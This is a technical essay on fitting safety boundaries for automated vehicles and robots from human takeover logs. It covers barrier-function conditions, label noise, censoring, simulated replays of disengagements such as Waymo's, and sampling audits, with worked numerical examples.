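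Takeover logs also fit the third condition awkwardly. The condition requires an example of a control that works, and Robey and colleagues advise experts to show how to move away from the unsafe set. A rescue shows this very well, but the usual labels put its first moments in the unsafe list, where the third condition does not apply. The controller's actions before the takeover are poor examples because they can violate the condition. If the car holds 20 m/s, h = d − v²/16 falls by 20 m every second. With α(h) = h per second, the condition allows this fall only while h is at least 20 m, which means a gap of at least 45 m.

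### Late labels conflict with the physics

Suppose that the program fits boundary functions of the form

h(d, v) = d − v²/(2b) − m

where b is the braking rate the boundary implies and m is an extra margin in metres. The real brakes manage 8 m/s². Under full braking,

dh/dt = −v + 8v/b = v(8/b − 1)

On the edge, where h = 0, the third condition (without slack) requires this to be at least zero, so b can be at most 8.

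A supervisor who takes over late violates this condition. If the takeovers at 20 m/s happen at 20 m and those at other speeds follow the same pattern, the labels imply b = 10 and m = 0. At 20 m/s on the learned edge, h then falls by 4 m per second even under full braking. No control can keep the car in the learned region, so the late labels produce a contradiction that can be detected.

If a supervisor takes over 10 m before the true edge at every speed, the fit gives b = 8 and m = 10. Full braking holds h constant, so the third condition is satisfied everywhere. The condition would also be satisfied with m = 100, which would keep a car travelling at 20 m/s at least 125 m from the obstacle, so it can't rule out a margin that is too large.

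The fitted region must also be checked against the keep-out set. A supervisor who is 5 m late at every speed gives b = 8 and m = −5. Full braking still holds h constant, but the region contains cars that stop up to 5 m past the face of the obstacle, so rejecting it requires knowing where the obstacle is. If the engineer excludes those stopping points by also requiring d ≥ 0, the contradiction appears on the new edge, where the region still accepts a car touching the obstacle at up to 8.9 m/s and no brake can stop the gap from shrinking further.

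In general, a region that reaches past the true edge must break the second or third condition somewhere, because a valid barrier region that excludes every failure lies inside the true safe set. But a broken condition does not prove that labels were late. For example, in a car limited to 40 m/s, the boundary d = 3v lies inside the true safe set at every speed, yet it fails the third condition above 24 m/s.

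When the conditions are penalties instead of strict requirements, enough late labels can outweigh the third condition and resolve the conflict against the physics. Suppose there is one late "safe" label at 22 m and 20 m/s. The true boundary (b = 8) gives that state a value of −3, which incurs a penalty of 3. A false boundary with b = 9.1 satisfies the label, but on its own edge h falls at 2.4 m/s under full braking, which incurs a penalty of 2.4 for the third condition. In the aircraft study, Robey and colleagues weighted safe labels by 2 and the third condition by 15. With these weights, the total penalty is 6 for the true boundary and 36 for the false one. Ten late labels raise the true boundary's total to 60, so the false boundary has the lower penalty unless the program checks the third condition at more points. An engineer should therefore look at which penalties remain after training,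 and where.

### Sparse checks and wrong dynamics

A program can check the third condition at only a finite number of states. Between those states, the fitted boundary may bulge past the true edge without violating any condition the program tests. For instance, a log with takeovers at 10 m/s and 20 m/s can't be used to detect a bulge at 15 m/s.

The slack γ_d can close these gaps. If the left-hand side of the third condition changes by at most L_q per unit of distance, the condition holds at every state within γ_d/L_q of a point where it was satisfied with slack γ_d. The number of checks this requires grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With γ_d = 0.05, as in the aircraft study, and an assumed L_q of 2, every state must lie within 0.025 units of a check. If each quantity ranges over 100 units, that takes on the order of 4,000 points per dimension. A car described by two numbers would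 need about 16 million checks, and two aircraft described by six numbers would need about 4 × 10²¹. Robey and colleagues verified all their conditions for a small two-dimensional example but relied on simulated flights for the aircraft.

Wrong dynamics are harder to notice, because every check may pass. If the engineer assumes the brakes can slow the car at 10 m/s², the late supervisor's boundary, 20 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, looks correct. A real car that starts braking there hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. If the engineer assumes only 6 m/s², the computed edge moves out to 33.3 m, and the program treats a correct "safe" label at 30 m as late.

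The third condition is most useful for systems with too many dimensions to calculate the true boundary directly, and sparse checks leave the largest gaps in these same systems.

### States without a takeover

Even if supervisors never made a mistake, a robot could avoid a takeover now and still be unable to avoid one later. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* makes this distinction precise by calling an action admissible only if some policy that avoids takeovers as far as possible would ever use it. An action that triggers no takeover can still be inadmissible, because it may lead to states where a takeover is unavoidable.

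For example, a supervisor might take over whenever time to collision falls below 3 s. At 30 m/s with 92 m to go, time to collision is 3.07 s, so the supervisor does not intervene. If the controller then brakes at 8 m/s², half a second later the car is travelling at 26 m/s with 78 m to go. Time to collision has dropped to 3 s, and the supervisor takes over. Softer braking would not have prevented this. The state at 92 m is labelled "safe" even though nothing the controller does from there can prevent a takeover.

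In effect, the states that trigger a takeover form a second keep-out set, and the corresponding safe set contains the states from which a robot can avoid takeovers indefinitely. The usual labels describe the keep-out set, whereas a robot avoiding takeovers needs to stay in the safe set. Imposing a barrier's third condition would find this safe set, but if the supervisor intervenes too late, the set could still include states from which a crash is certain.

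The goal of avoiding takeovers also leaves open what the robot should do. The braking car, for example, can avoid them by stopping 15 m short of the obstacle or by never driving at all. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* describes a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest takeovers form one of its faces. That face is a single point if the supervisor steps in at every departure from one ideal policy, but it is large if only one bad action in one state triggers a takeover.

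This freedom is partly useful, because a safety boundary should rule out dangerous states without ranking the rest. But it also affects the data, because a robot that learns to stay far from the obstacle stops producing labels near the boundary, where the engineer needs them most.

To choose among the remaining policies, the paper proposes Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, which keeps the robot close to the policy it had before. The robot maximises

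−(expected takeovers) − ω × (departure from the earlier policy)

summed over time, where ω sets the strength of the second term. The optimal solution never has more expected takeovers than the earlier policy. By contrast, the method of Luo and colleagues, which learns only to avoid takeovers, has no earlier policy in its objective.

Both methods were tested with simulated supervisors on a spacecraft landing task. In the test with a weak signal, takeovers occurred only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. Luo and colleagues' method learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground, while Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning learned to land. The next test delayed each takeover by a fixed number of steps.

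| Delay | Successful landings, Luo and colleagues | Successful landings, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| 20 steps | 35% | 99% |
| 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps | 2% | 99% |

The stability in the last column comes largely from the earlier policy, which had learned from demonstrations by an expert program, rather than from immunity to delay. When the researchers substituted an earlier policy that had no information about landing except the takeover signal, the success rate stayed near 50%. Landing success also does not show whether the robot located the supervisor's boundary correctly, because a policy that already lands well can succeed with a badly placed boundary if it rarely goes near it.

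The tests with random errors are more useful for boundary fitting. Even when the supervisor missed 99% of the needed takeovers, landings succeeded 95% of the time after fine-tuning. Missed takeovers only weaken the signal, because with a share p missing, the average penalty falls to 1 − p of its full size. Unneeded takeovers did more harm. When 99% of runs were expected to contain at least one, success fell to 61%, about the same as with Luo and colleagues' method.

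According to *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, the difference arises because even an unneeded takeover ends the run, so nobody sees what would have followed. A driving log also lacks a record of what would have happened without the takeover, which is the evidence that could show it came too early.

### Comparing treatments of label noise

Leaving a band of states unlabelled around each takeover, as in the sandwich-robot study, avoids training on the most doubtful labels. In a barrier fit, the third condition still applies inside the band. If states at 20 m/s are labelled "safe" beyond 45 m and "unsafe" below 15 m, the labels allow the boundary to lie anywhere between. The physics rules out 15 to 25 m, so the boundary could still lie anywhere from 25 to 45 m.

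Soft labels replace "safe" and "unsafe" with a probability. Suppose that a driver travelling at 20 m/s takes over 25 m from an obstacle, and that latency averages 1 s with a standard deviation of 0.3 s. The driver probably decided to take over about 45 m from the obstacle, with a standard deviation of 6 m. The training targets for the probability of "unsafe" would be 0.16 at 51 m, 0.5 at 45 m and 0.84 at 39 m. The fitted boundary would still include the driver's margin, as it does when the takeover is attributed to states across a range of delays.

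An engineer can also penalise some errors more than others. If the penalty for accepting an unsafe state is nine times the penalty for rejecting a safe one, the program should reject every state with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. This moves the boundary away from the obstacle whether the labels are early or late.

Noise-corrected losses start from known rates of wrong labels. Let r₁ be the share of safe states that carry an "unsafe" label and r₂ the share of unsafe states that carry a "safe" one. Then

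P(label "unsafe" | x) = r₁ + (1 − r₁ − r₂) × P(unsafe | x)

and the program can solve for the last term. With r₁ = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.1, for example, an "unsafe" label in 60% of cases means an even chance that the state is unsafe. The correction assumes that errors are equally common everywhere within each class. Takeover errors are not, since they cluster around the edge.

The table applies these ideas to two supervisors at 20 m/s. Their takeover distances are normally distributed, with means of 35 m for the early supervisor and 15 m for the late one, and a standard deviation of 5 m for each. A state counts as unsafe if the supervisor has taken over by the time that state is reached. The true edge of the safe set is at 25 m.

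| Treatment | Early supervisor | Late supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fit | 35 m | 15 m |
| Accepting an unsafe state costs nine times as much | 41.4 m | 21.4 m |
| Noise-corrected loss | 34.4 m | 17.6 m |
| Conformal warning for 90% of takeovers | 41.4 m | 21.4 m |
| Plain fit with a strict third condition | 35 m | 25 m or more |

The noise correction uses the right average error rates, which are 10% of the safe states between 25 and 125 m for the early supervisor and 40% of the lost states below 25 m for the late one. It still removes only 0.6 m of the early supervisor's 10 m error and 2.6 m of the late supervisor's. The early supervisor has already taken over in 84% of runs at 30 m and in practically none at 60 m, so the 10% average is too low at 30 m and too high at 60 m.

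Another option is to treat uninterrupted states as unlabelled, because some of them are dangerous states that the supervisor missed. If π is the share of dangerous states among them, the program can estimate its loss as

π × E_T[loss if unsafe] + E_U[loss if safe] − π × E_T[loss if safe]

where E_T averages over takeover states and E_U over uninterrupted ones. The last term removes the expected contribution of the hidden dangerous states. The engineer has to supply π, and the takeover states must be a representative sample of the dangerous ones. The second requirement is the weaker point, since a successful rescue proves that the takeover state was safe. The method would suit the log better with the roles reversed, so that rescued states count as confirmed safe and all others as unlabelled.

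Conformal calibration leaves the boundary function unchanged and chooses a warning level from past takeovers. Suppose an engineer has 19 takeovers at the same speed and wants at least a 90% chance that a warning comes before the next one. The rule multiplies 19 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 18, and places the warning at the 18th shortest takeover distance. The next takeover is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 distances, so it comes at or below the warning distance at least 90% of the time. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 takeovers.

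The calculation requires no assumptions about the shape of the boundary function or the distribution of distances, only that new takeovers arise in the same way as old ones. This assumption can fail after a software update or a change of supervisor. With plenty of data, the warning for the late supervisor in the table comes at 21.4 m. It precedes nine takeovers out of ten, as intended, but comes too late for the car to stop.

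### Hard cuts from directional corrections

All these treatments let later data offset an earlier label. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, use corrections to eliminate possibilities for good. Their robot runs model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead and carries out the first step. Every plan ξ must satisfy a learned safety constraint

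φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0

where the φs are features chosen by the engineer and the θs are unknown weights. A person corrects the robot with a direction such as "left" or "slow down". Its size does not matter, so an overly strong push does no more harm than a gentle one. Each correction narrows the range of weights that the program still considers possible.

This approach can learn from little data. Xie and colleagues report that users taught a robot arm to pour water, and two simulated robots to do other tasks, with tens of corrections. They also prove a limit on the number of corrections needed. For example, if each correction halves the remaining range of weights, and the weights acceptable to the user fill one thousandth of the original range, there can be at most nine corrections, because a tenth correction would leave less than one thousandth. If no weights remain, the program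 reports that the chosen features cannot express what the user wants.

Xie and colleagues also label the states before a takeover differently from the usual method. They assume that users typically correct the robot while it is still inside the region they consider safe, since correcting a car after a crash is useless. They therefore count the whole trajectory before a correction as safe in the user's eyes, even if the correction is an emergency stop. This fits better with the fact that a successful rescue proves the takeover state was still recoverable, but if the user reacted slowly, the program would accept states that the user already disliked.

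Hard cuts leave no room for mistaken labels. Suppose the only unknown is the braking rate b on which a driver bases the boundary. It could be anywhere between 2 and 12 m/s², and this driver's value is 6, which puts the boundary at 33.3 m when the car is travelling at 20 m/s. If the driver is startled and says "slow down" at 50 m, the program places the boundary at 50 m or more, which eliminates every b above 4, including the correct one. If the driver later says "speed up" at 40 m, the program also requires b to be at least 5, and no possible value remains. It would then report that the features are inadequate, even though the cause was a single nervous correction.

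A program that gave each correction a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong would recover from a mistaken one. The first correction would divide the odds of the conflicting values by 19, and an equally reliable correction in the opposite direction would restore them. Neither program would find the true edge from a driver who consistently corrects too early, but the one that makes hard cuts would discard it sooner. With hard cuts, a sincere "slow down" at 35 m eliminates every braking rate above 5.7 m/s², including the car's actual rate of 8 m/s².

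## Checking takeovers against what would have happened without them

Engineers cannot use the labels alone to recover the outcome that a takeover prevented. They can try to reconstruct it statistically, or replay the situation in a simulator without the human.

### Takeovers as censoring

*The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* defines right-censoring as knowing that an event had not occurred by some time but being unable to follow the case any further. Let T be the time at which the controller would have hit the obstacle and C the time of the takeover. The log records only the smaller of the two, min(T, C), and which one it was.

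Standard corrections assume that censoring is non-informative, meaning that the time at which observation stopped gives no information about what would have happened next. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, treats attempts as censored if they time out or an operator stops them, and counts hard failures separately. The assumption is reasonable for timeouts, because the time limit doesn't depend on how well the robot is doing, but it fails when a supervisor takes over because failure looks near.

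Suppose a car approaches an obstacle 1,000 times, and the controller, left alone, would hit it in 100 of those approaches. The driver takes over in 95 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900. The remaining 860 approaches are uninterrupted, and 5 of them end in a crash. The usual correction assumes that the interrupted approaches would have turned out like the rest, so it estimates the controller's crash risk as 5/860, or 0.6%, when the true risk is 10%. If the driver had instead taken over in 140 approaches chosen at random, the same calculation would have given about 10%.

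Medicine has the same problem, because doctors treat the patients who seem most likely to get worse. In *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, Dyagilev and Saria (2015) explain that if doctors always treat a certain group of high-risk patients in time, those patients never suffer the adverse event, and a program that learns to score severity from later outcomes gives their symptoms a low score. A hospital that relied on the score might leave such patients untreated. Similarly, a program that learned from crashes alone would rate 27 m at 20 m/s as safe if drivers had always taken over by then. The usual takeover labels err in the opposite direction by counting every such state as a failure.

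Part of the confusion comes from not specifying which risk is meant. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four risks that a medical prediction might refer to, and each has a counterpart for takeovers. In the example, suppose two of the 95 needed takeovers come too late to prevent a crash.

| Question about an approach | Medical name | Answer |
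|---|---|---|
| Does the car crash, whoever is driving by then? | Ignore treatment | 0.7% |
| Does it crash, or does the driver take over? | Composite | 14.5% |
| Does it crash before any takeover? | While untreated | 0.5% |
| Would it crash if nobody ever took over? | Hypothetical | 10% |

Only the last question concerns the policy's safe set. Van Geloven and colleagues list the conditions for answering it from records, and takeover logs tend to violate two of them. The first, exchangeability, requires the record to contain everything that affects both the decision to intervene and the outcome, but drivers often react to things that the log omits. The second, positivity, requires some cases of every kind in which nobody intervened. If every driver has taken over by 20 m, the log has no record of what the controller does from there. Engineers also cannot check from the log whether exchangeability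 holds. *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* explains that no one can test the assumption of independent censoring with observed data, although adjusting for the recorded variables makes it more plausible.

### An intervention-censored critic

In robot learning, the hidden outcome causes a further problem, because success after a rescue can make the earlier mistake look good. *TORL-VLA* (2026) trained a robot arm with fingertip force sensors to put a coffee cup into a tight holder, close a latch and move an egg. The program learns a critic, a function that estimates the future reward of an action. If the robot jams the latch and a person frees it and finishes the task, an ordinary critic gives the jamming action some of the credit for the success.

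*TORL-VLA* adds a second critic that blocks this credit. The robot acts in chunks of ten steps, which take half a second. When a chunk mostly under robot control precedes one mostly under human control, a marker m equals 1, and otherwise it equals 0. Until the task ends, the second critic learns to match

target = R − c × m + (1 − m) × γ¹⁰ × Q_next

where R is the reward during the chunk, c the cost of a takeover, γ the discount factor and Q_next the estimated value of what follows. *TORL-VLA* sets c to 1 and γ to 0.99. Suppose that a chunk earns nothing itself and leads to a state worth 0.9, because a person is about to rescue the task. An ordinary critic would learn a target of 0.81 for that chunk. The new critic learns −1.

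On the latch task, the second critic ranked a chunk from just before a takeover as worse than an ordinary chunk 99.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the ordinary critic. But the second critic had been trained on these same chunks, so the comparison measures fit more than prediction. Of the last 50 training episodes, 40% needed no takeover, compared with 12% in a version without the second critic. After training, the full system placed the cup in all 30 trials and the version without the second critic did so in 27, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

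The method fills in the missing outcome with a fixed penalty, rather than leaving it open as the word "censored" suggests. This amounts to the composite question in the table above. A takeover by a nervous operator brings the same penalty as one that saved the egg. *TORL-VLA* acknowledges the assumption that interventions reliably indicate when the robot is about to fail. The method prevents undeserved credit, but it can't show which takeovers were needed.

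### Three ways to replay a takeover

A simulator can supply the missing run. The engineer loads the recorded state at the takeover and lets the situation continue, and the result depends on who or what then controls the car:

- If the automatic controller continues, the replay tests the policy's safe set. A takeover was needed if this replay ends in contact.
- If the best available control takes over, the replay tests the safe set.
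- If another human drives, the replay tests human skill.

Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 m/s. The controller brakes at 5 m/s², which stops the car in 40 m. Full braking reaches 8 m/s² and stops it in 25 m. The other human is ready at the pedal but brakes at 6 m/s², which stops it in 33.3 m.

| Gap at takeover | Controller continues | Best control | Another human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | stops | stops | stops |
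| 35 m | contact | stops | stops |
| 27 m | contact | stops | contact |
| 22 m | contact | contact | contact |

An engineer who ran only the controller's replay would put the last three takeovers in the same class, although one was easy to rescue, one needed an expert and one could not be rescued.

For the braking car, the best control is known, but in heavier traffic an engineer can only try a number of candidates. *XMind* (2026) does this for a driving program based on a language model. It copies a saved driving state, applies an action and runs several policies under different traffic conditions. It counts the action as recoverable under a condition if at least one policy avoids a collision. As with human rescues, one success is conclusive for that condition, but if every policy fails, an untried one might still have avoided the collision.

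Success under every condition can also be misleading, because *XMind* allows a different policy for each condition. Suppose a pedestrian may step to the car's left or right. In each case, the car can avoid the pedestrian by swerving the other way. But if the car must swerve before the pedestrian moves, no control is safe in both cases, so the state lies outside the robust safe set.

The result of a human replay depends on which driver it models. Waymo, a driverless-car company, compares its software in simulated emergencies with a reference driver whose response time and braking come from recordings of ordinary driving (Waymo, 2020). Using Waymo's test operators as the reference would give a different result, because the company selects them for good driving records and trains them in defensive driving.

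### Waymo's simulated disengagements

The most detailed public account of controller replays also comes from Waymo. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators on board, and 65,000 miles without an operator up to September 2020. For each disengagement, the analysis went as follows:

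1. The car's software received the recorded motion and sensor data from before the disengagement, and a simulation computed how the car would have continued for the next few seconds.
2. The program checked whether the simulated car overlapped the recorded position of any other road user.
3. If it did, a model of human collision avoidance replaced the recorded motion of that road user.
4. If contact remained, the analysts estimated its severity from the speed, the angle and the object struck.

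Schwall and colleagues ran the software version that had been driving at the time of each disengagement. Running a newer version would have tested a different policy's safe set. It would also have made that policy look better than it was, because its developers had already learned from the same disengagements.

The data contain 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. In two of the 29, the car touched something on the road, but the simulation predicted a worse impact without the operator. None of the 47 would be expected to cause severe injuries, though eight involved an actual or expected airbag deployment. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so by this measure fewer than one in a thousand was needed. With 29 simulated contacts, that implies at least 29,000 disengagements in total. The share is so low partly because Schwall and colleagues count every exit from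 automated mode, and only a tiny fraction of these had to do with safety. It is therefore a poor measure of how often an operator who reacted to a threat was right.

None of the actual or simulated contacts involved a fixed object. If the simulations are right, every takeover in front of a stationary obstacle was unnecessary, and a boundary fitted to those takeovers would have reflected only the operators' behavior.

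The result of a replay depends on how other road users are assumed to behave. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who turns out not to be crossing. The operator takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If a replay lets the car slow down but keeps the driver behind on the recorded path, it shows a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. In another case, a vehicle came towards the Waymo car on the wrong side of the road. The analysts assumed that the other driver was impaired and would not swerve, so the simulation, in which the Waymo car stopped in its lane, ended in an impact at 29 mph. If the other driver had been alert, there might have been no contact.

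The order of the steps also biases the count. The model of human behaviour is applied only after an overlap, so it can rule out a suspected contact but cannot find one where the recorded paths missed each other. Schwall and colleagues accept that some simulated contacts might never have happened and that some runs without contact might have ended in one, for instance if the other driver had been distracted.

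*DRARL* (2025) tries to sort disengagements without replaying the controller. It samples 1,000 possible futures for each nearby object from a learned traffic model and looks for behaviour to which the model assigns almost no probability. In one test, it traced a disengagement to the moment a car unexpectedly began to overtake. Dating the cause this way could help to measure reaction latency. The method recognised 2,221 of 2,400 frames from casual disengagements, or 92.5%. But detecting unusual behaviour doesn't establish whether the controller was about to fail, because a controller can handle a strange manoeuvre well and still hit a parked car that behaves as expected.

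### Auditing a thousand takeovers

When replays are slow, a random sample is enough to estimate how many takeovers were needed. Suppose a log holds 1,000 takeovers, and an engineer replays 100 of them at random, letting the controller continue in each. If 12 replays end in contact, an estimated 120 of the 1,000 takeovers were needed, with a 95% interval from about 70 to 200. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many replays.

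We can use the same 100 replays to correct a boundary. Suppose all the takeovers happen at 20 m/s and the boundary fitted to them is 55 m from the obstacle, so the fitted value is h = D − 55. The controller's braking varies slightly from run to run.

| Gap at takeover | Fitted value h | Replays | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 m | −25 to −15 m | 10 | 8 |
| 40–50 m | −15 to −5 m | 20 | 3 |
| 50–60 m | −5 to 5 m | 40 | 1 |
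| 60–70 m | 5 to 15 m | 30 | 0 |

A logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve for probabilities, fitted to the middle of each band gives

P(contact) = 1/(1 + e^(4.15 + 0.267h))

The chance of contact reaches one half at h = −15.5 m, which is 39.5 m from the obstacle and close to the 40 m that a controller braking at 5 m/s² needs to stop. An engineer who tolerates a 5% chance of contact would move the boundary only 4.5 m closer to the obstacle, while one who tolerates 1% would have to move it 1.7 m further away. All these numbers are rough because they are based on 12 contacts.

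The correction gives only the edge of the policy's safe set. To learn about the true edge, which is at 25 m, the engineer would have to replay the takeovers with full braking. All 100 replays would end without contact, because nobody in this log took over closer than 25 m, so they would give only an upper limit on the true edge.

Replaying only the takeovers that look dangerous overstates the rate of contact and places the boundary too far from the obstacle, even though most of the other replays would show no contact. Suppose that reviewers select 90% of the takeovers that would have ended in contact and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 takeovers, they select 108 that would have ended in contact and 176 that would not, so 38% of their replays end in contact, compared with 12% if they had replayed all 1,000. At every value of h, the selection multiplies the odds of contact by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. This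 moves the whole curve outwards by ln(4.5)/0.267 = 5.6 m and puts the apparent even-odds point 45.1 m from the obstacle.

This bias is most extreme in records that begin with a crash. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) drew all its disengagements from crash reports and found that 68% led straight to a collision. In Waymo's full log, the share was below 0.1%.

An engineer can still concentrate on the alarming cases as long as the others keep a known chance of selection. For example, the engineer could replay all 284 alarming cases above and a random tenth of the remaining 716, then count each contact in the second group ten times. This weighting removes the bias, but a single contact in the second group then has a large effect on the total.

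### What a replay can get wrong

The interval from 7% to 20% accounts for sampling error but not for simulator error. If the simulator shows contact in 5% of harmless cases and misses 10% of real contacts, then 12 contacts in 100 replays correspond to a true share of about 8%. False contacts matter more when needed takeovers are rarer. At a true rate of one in a thousand, a false contact in one of every thousand harmless cases would double the count.

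Errors in the simulator's physics shift the estimated boundary. If the simulated controller brakes at 5.5 m/s² and the real one at 5, the simulated car will stop from 20 m/s in 36.4 m instead of 40 m. For any takeover where the car had between 36.4 and 40 m to stop, the simulation will wrongly show that it would have stopped in time without the driver. Waymo uses closed-course tests to check that hard braking in the simulator matches that of the real car.

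Other people's reactions are harder to check. *CounterScene* (2026) took recorded scenes that had ended safely and changed the behaviour of one vehicle. In one scene, a car from a side road had given way, and when the program stopped it from doing so, the merge ended in a collision. A replay that keeps other vehicles on their recorded paths assumes that any that gave way would do so again.

The problem disappears over a short enough time because nobody has had time to respond. For this reason, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) limits its predictions to about the first second after the car's action changes. A controller that brakes from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² takes four seconds to stop, so most of the braking would fall beyond that limit.

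For longer replays, Schwall and colleagues suggest modelling a range of responses instead of one and reporting a probability of contact. Suppose the driver behind can avoid a collision only by reacting within 1.3 s, and one driver in five is slower than that. A model that always reacts after 1 s predicts no contact in ten such takeovers, but the expected number is two.

Rare outcomes also require large samples. If one takeover in a thousand was needed, an audit of 100 has a 90% chance of finding none, and being 95% sure of seeing at least one would take about 3,000 replays. If 100 replays show no contact, the true share could still be as high as 3%. Serious crashes are rarer still, and Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles are too few to draw conclusions about them.

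A perfect simulator would leave one gap open. The audit starts from takeovers, so it never examines a danger that the supervisor overlooked.

### Near misses and track tests

Where the supervisor did nothing, the log already contains the controller's own run. A crash will be noticed, but a narrow escape will show up only if near misses are recorded. That record can use the smallest distance l that the car kept from the obstacle, which is the quantity that defines V_π. If a car stops by itself 1 m short of the obstacle, V_π is 1 m in every state of that approach, whether or not the driver was paying attention.

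Replays can also record how far short of contact they stop. Two replays that stop 1 m and 20 m short both count as "no contact" in the audit, but only the first comes from a state near the edge of the policy's safe set. Recording the distance therefore allows a more precise fit from the same number of runs. Waymo's analysts look for near misses as well as collisions when they simulate a disengagement.

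However, a small distance can have several causes. A precise controller may routinely stop 1 m behind a parked car, while another car may avoid a collision by 5 m only because someone else braked hard. Near misses with other road users therefore depend on how those people react, as replays do.

On a closed track, an engineer can let the controller keep driving in situations where every supervisor on a public road would take over. This restores the positivity that takeover logs lack. The car approaches a soft dummy at 20 m/s, and the engineer hands control to the software at a chosen gap. If the car stops in time from 55 m but hits the dummy from 25 m, the next test starts at 40 m, and each result halves the remaining range. Five such tests narrow the 30 m range to about 1 m if the controller behaves the same way every time. If its behavior varies, the engineer needs to repeat the test at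 each gap.

Engineers could locate the true edge in the same way by having a test driver or a robot brake fully from the same gaps. Both results apply only to one dummy on one surface, and the controller's result applies only to one software version. A track test can't reproduce the bend, the glare or the hesitant cyclist that made a supervisor on the road take over, so engineers need the takeover log to decide which situations to build.
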